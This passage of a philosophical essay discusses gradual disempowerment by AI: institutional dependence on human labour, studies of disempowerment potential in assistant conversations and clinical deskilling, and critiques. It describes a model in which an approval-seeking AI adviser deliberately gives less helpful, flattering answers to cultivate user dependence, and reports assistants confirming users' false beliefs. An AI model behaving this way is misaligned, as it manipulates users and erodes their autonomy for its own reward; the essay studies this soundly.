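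This change would let the 990 roofers win, but it could weaken the protection that made Scanlon's test attractive. If burdens are always added up, enough customers saving a cent each might outweigh one roofer's death. Some philosophers therefore add up burdens only when each is roughly as serious as those on the other side. The roofers' $30 losses could then be added together and weighed against the specialists' $50 gains, but the customers' one-cent savings could not be added together and weighed against a death.

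Another of Parfit's examples is awkward for that compromise. Suppose a community of 1,051,200 people must repeatedly choose between giving one member an extra year of life and giving every other member an extra minute. A year seems so much more important than a minute that they choose the year each time, until everyone has had a turn. Each person gains a year. But a year contains 525,600 minutes, so if they had always chosen the minutes, each person would have gained about two years.

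Someone who favours the compromise could accept that a community facing all these choices should always give the minutes, but hold that it should give the year if the choice will arise only once. Parfit's supporters can object that a year is worth the same to the person who gets it, however many similar choices follow. The difference is that each person who gives up a year gets about two years back in minutes when the choice keeps coming up, but nothing when it comes up only once.

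## Gradual disempowerment by AI

A vote on harnesses protects roofers only while their firm needs them, or while a government that needs their taxes and votes can make the firm respect the result. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which companies and governments no longer need people much. In this future, they replace people with AI one task at a time, each for an ordinary reason such as cost or speed. Nobody chooses the cumulative outcome, in which people have lost most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state, and with it the means to change course.

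Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning gets better at optimizing for what people can measure instead of what they want. In 2021, Andrew Critch described another in which automated companies trade mostly with one another until they no longer depend on human workers or customers.

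### Why institutions serve people

The argument consists of six claims. "Alignment" here means how far a system gives people what they want.

1. Economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned partly through deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
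3. If AI supplies the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of alignment in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

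The argument depends mostly on the second claim. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so most businesses have to attract human workers, customers or both. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and run offices, and any of these people may refuse an order. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the argument, highlights this as a strong point: culture has had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, but it won't have to if AI does the work.

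No society has yet managed without human labour, so the evidence is indirect. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live mainly on oil or similar revenue and tend to be less responsive to citizens they don't need to tax. But Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, and pensioners have plenty of political influence in many countries, though few do paid work. A defender of the argument could reply that Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and that pensioners' votes count because officials and soldiers would refuse to help anyone cancel an election. This reply seems plausible, and it suggests that replacing people in government and the security forces is more dangerous than replacing them in offices and factories.

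*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first claim. If institutions already serve people badly, the feedback that should correct them may be too weak for any remedy to rely on. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that AI could weaken whatever alignment institutions have, not that institutions satisfy everyone. This is enough to support the warning, but not the remedies that depend on that feedback.

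### From an insurer's decision to a citizen's vote

Suppose Eva is one of 300 people who settle claims for an insurance company.

1. AI can settle most claims for less, so the insurer replaces the 300 and lowers its premiums. Its rivals follow because they would otherwise lose customers, much like the firms in the AI layoff trap.
2. Eva finds only part-time work. People like her have less to spend, so shops and manufacturers have less reason to make what they want, while the insurers spend more on computing.
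3. The government raises less from wages and more from the profits of companies that use AI. It pays Eva a benefit. It used to need her taxes, and now she needs its money.
4. The companies spend some of their profits on lobbying against limits on automation and on advertising its advantages. Eva gets much of her news from an AI assistant that one of them sells.
5. To save money and keep up with other countries, the government automates its offices and much of its policing. A strike by people like Eva would cost it little, and there are fewer officers who could refuse to break up a protest.
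6. Eva still votes. But AI systems draft the laws, few people can follow them, and a government that ignores her loses neither revenue nor staff.

The example is invented, and a country could stop at any of these steps. But Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why companies, governments or users would want to take each kind of step, and they argue that the obvious remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. A guaranteed income would make Eva more dependent on a government that needs her less and less. If the government regulates what AI assistants tell her, it gains more control over what she hears. Giving voters more direct power helps less if companies can use AI to shape what voters want.

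Eva might end this series poor or quite comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*, people keep or increase their wealth but lose their share of influence. Suppose the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while households' share of spending falls from 70% to 10%. Households then spend 100 instead of 70, but they direct only a tenth of the economy. Someone who cares about having a say as well as what she can buy may prefer the starting point. Someone who cares only about what she can buy will prefer the outcome, so she could object only that something better was available or that nobody authorised the change.

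In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer reliably meet their basic needs. For example, companies that run on AI might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable in an economy that looked rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. Many people who accept the relative version will doubt the absolute one, because a small share of a very large economy could still feed everyone if people kept the legal and political power to hold on to it.

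### The five conditions of the chain argument

The first condition, that everyone affected is asked, plainly fails. The insurer needed its customers' agreement to sell them cheaper policies, but it didn't need Eva's agreement to end her job, and nobody consulted the citizens whose taxes the government stopped needing. This failure has the strongest evidence, because companies already reorganise work without the agreement of the people who lose by it.

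The fifth condition, that refusing a step leaves things as they were, fails almost as clearly. An insurer that keeps its claims handlers may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind a rival. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it withdrew its promise to pause unilaterally. For most industries, the only evidence is this reasoning about competition, which applies only where AI is cheaper or better at the work.

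People also don't know the result of each step, as the third condition requires. Nobody can see how much one replacement reduces citizens' influence over the state, and the early results may be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. Workers who judged by the first few years would ask for more automation. The model simulates one possible path, so it shows how people could be misled but doesn't predict that they will be.

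The fourth condition, that people and their preferences stay the same, probably fails over a few decades. Children who grow up with AI companions and AI news may want different things than their parents did, and they will make later decisions without having known life before these changes. Elster's test for adapted preferences is to restore the old conditions, which would be hard once nobody knew how to settle a claim without AI.

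Only the second condition can still hold. A manager who hands one more decision to AI each month without noticing any difference may resemble the self-torturer, but the argument works just as well if everyone's preferences are transitive.

These failures explain how people could end up worse off, but not why they couldn't go back. To prevent a return, the steps have to produce lock-in, as early purchases did in Arthur's model. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests that the steps would produce it by destroying expertise. An institution that treats human judgement as slow and expensive will use it less, its staff will get worse at it, and handing the next decision to AI will look even more sensible. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have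 formal ways to contest AI decisions. These numbers deserve little weight, because the simulation assumes the mechanisms it is meant to illustrate. The reasoning about skills is more persuasive, and researchers can test it.

### Who could have agreed to the result

People often say that users have chosen AI, and many have. But the choices open to different people are very unequal.

| | What she can accept or refuse | What she has no say in |
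|---|---|---|
| A customer who buys the cheaper insurance | Her own policy | The handlers' jobs, and how the insurer uses its profits |
| A handler whose employer tells her to work with AI | The job, if she can afford to leave it | Whether the employer later replaces her |
| A claimant whose case an AI system decides | Which insurer to use, until they all use AI | How the system judges her claim |
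| A citizen who never uses AI | Nothing | How much the government needs people like her |

The customer comes closest to consenting. On the narrow view of what consent covers, she agreed to an insurance policy and perhaps to having a machine assess her claims, but not to a government that can ignore its voters. Even if her agreement covered that result, she could only give up her own right to object to it. The citizen in the last row hasn't agreed to anything, and the customer can't agree on the citizen's behalf.

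It doesn't follow that anyone wronged the citizen, just as Eva had no right to a job at the insurer for life. But political influence is different, at least in a democracy, because citizens have a right to an equal part in choosing their government. So a series of steps, most of which nobody had a right to block, could take away something everyone had a right to. Nozick would have to say this can't happen unless some step was unjust. His critics can cite it as an unusually good example of why institutions have to monitor the cumulative outcome.

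A legislature could ask voters about the whole path, for example by proposing limits on automation in the police and the courts. The vote would have to happen while voters could still enforce the result. Even then, outvoted citizens and people not yet born would not have consented.

### Evidence from conversations and colonoscopies

Some studies have looked for small-scale versions of these effects. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

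They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really her own, or acts against her values. Because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone's values were, they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has this potential if, for instance, the assistant confirms a user's belief that the police are stalking her, or writes every message she sends to her boyfriend. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the transcripts. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and another rated the potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

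| What the ratings counted | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| A user in a severely vulnerable state | about 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were therefore rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of the first kind. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them regretted it at once, and "it wasn't me" was a recurring phrase. Most users who had taken on a false belief expressed no regret and kept believing it.

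Two further findings come from a separate set of conversations, on which users chose to give feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over that year, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. New models came out in May, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Users also gave conversations with this level of potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train models on such approval may be rewarding disempowerment, although some of these users may simply like to defer to someone else.

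The rates could be too high or too low. A user who regrets following advice may never return to report it, so the measured rate of actual harm is probably too low. More than 95% of the AI ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured the loss of a skill more directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

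That is a fall of about a fifth, though the margin of error puts it anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study compared different patients in the two periods and did not assign them at random, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall. If AI did cause it, a hospital that switched the system off would not regain its old detection rate, at least for a while. Patients might still do better overall if the AI stayed on and found more adenomas than the doctors had found alone.

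We can't tell from either study whether a society is losing influence over its institutions. Sharma and colleagues examined single conversations with one company's product, and the Polish study covered one skill over six months. Eva's story could happen even if the assistant gave every user honest advice that suited her own values, because the insurer would still have a reason to replace its claims handlers. People could also become bad at finding adenomas or writing to their partners without losing any control over their government.

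### An adviser that a user gradually stops checking

The endoscopists could at least have practised without the AI. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks what happens to someone who is always free to ignore an AI system's advice but checks it less the longer she uses it. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows it turn by turn and couldn't work out the route on her own.

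In his model, ε is the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds dependence and δ is how quickly dependence fades. The adviser, which Oberman calls an oracle, earns approval in every round. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that flatters or engages the user so that she relies on it more. The second kind earns less approval now. But users who already defer to the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so extra reliance pays off in every later round.

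Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence costs 0.1 of approval at once. The first such message raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 to the adviser's approval in each later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before, and reliance doesn't fade. The later gains then come to:

- about 0.097 if the adviser's memory of the user is wiped after 15 rounds, which is less than the cost
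- about 0.102 if it is wiped after 16 rounds, which is more than the cost

So the adviser that earns the most approval never cultivates dependence in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. If the sessions never end, its best plan is to send 64 messages that cultivate dependence and then return to giving the most helpful answers. By then the user follows its advice about 47% of the time. In the example, she would always do a hard task she values if she acted alone, but the adviser always recommends an easier one. She has therefore lost nearly half of what she could have secured for herself.

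She could have refused every piece of advice. A safety test at launch would have found nothing wrong, because no single message influences her much and her reliance grows only after launch. Oberman shows that an enforced limit on ε protects what she can still achieve by her own choices, and that wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to cultivate her. Neither measure undoes decisions she has already made on its advice, and wiping the assistant's memory does not teach the driver how to find her way.

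This is a theory about one relationship and contains no data on users. The thumbs-up ratings that Sharma and colleagues counted give some support to its assumption that reliance raises approval, though their study measured something rather different. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a strange turn in the directions that there must be traffic ahead. Oberman notes that the officials who set a limit on reliance may be relying on AI too, which brings the problem back to the level of whole societies.

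### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. These accounts describe feedback that makes each loss worse but ignore feedback that would slow it. People who lose jobs and status tend to organise, as did the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. The people AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Others will depend on AI for their living and defend it, so he expects conflict between the two sides instead of a quiet decline.

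He also doubts that the path would be the same everywhere, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different laws and institutions. People may also react to AI before it arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which these reactions become strong enough to change how others develop and use AI. Predicting disempowerment could then help prevent it.

This is a good objection to treating Eva's story as a forecast, but a weaker one to the incentives behind the story. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance gets harder over time because strikes and protests work when somebody needs the people who take part. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by striking while the studios still needed them. If the argument is right, the important question is whether resistance comes early enough. Jedlička's concessions fit this view. He accepts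 that the Luddites had little lasting effect, that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

The events of 2026 are evidence against the view that society is passive, but they don't yet show resistance overcoming competition. The AI employees' letter in July and Amodei's call for a slowdown in September show that people have noticed the danger, including some close to the decisions. However, both appeals were about how fast companies improve their models, not about whether insurers should keep their claims handlers or governments their officials. Few firm commitments have followed.

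In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (February 2025), Jan Kulveit had complained about a different sort of critic. He describes readers who follow the economic argument but avoid its implications for the state and culture, often by turning to a detail such as whether machines will ever give better massages. Others, he says, treat the whole argument as a retelling of Christiano's. His complaint may well be true of some readers, but it doesn't answer Jedlička, who takes all three domains seriously and disagrees about how people will respond.

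### When handing over control is no loss

Some critics could accept Eva's story but deny that it shows disempowerment. If people hand over decisions willingly and like what they get, it isn't obvious that they have lost anything. Sharma and colleagues agree that losing a skill need not disempower anybody. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars now that phones give directions, and few people are worse off for it. Sharma and colleagues also don't count deference as a harm in itself, since people may have good reasons to let someone else decide.

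*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and to achieve them reliably. A person can give up control at one level and keep it at a higher one, as a company director does when she stops answering her own post. The paper also discusses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's 2022 argument that control isn't always good and losing it isn't always bad. Control over oneself is usually worth having, but control over other people often isn't. A town that replaced corrupt building inspectors with an honest AI system would take control away from the inspectors, and the residents might be glad.

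It matters whether people can still change an arrangement they agreed to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone isn't enough. By that standard, a woman who lets AI manage her savings has lost nothing important as long as she can read the accounts and move her money.

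This answers much of the worry about willing users, but less of the worry about whole societies. The woman can dismiss her AI adviser by herself, whereas Eva can't bring back the claims department or make the government need her taxes again. A user's satisfaction also doesn't show that the people her choice affects are satisfied.

Keeping the ability to change course also costs money. Suppose a council lets AI plan its bus routes but keeps two human planners who could take over. In a normal year the planners seem a waste of money, so every budget committee has a good reason to let them go. Sahoo proposes protecting this kind of spending from yearly budget pressure by requiring a supermajority to change it. The council would then need broad agreement to dismiss the planners, even though it stopped relying on them without needing any.
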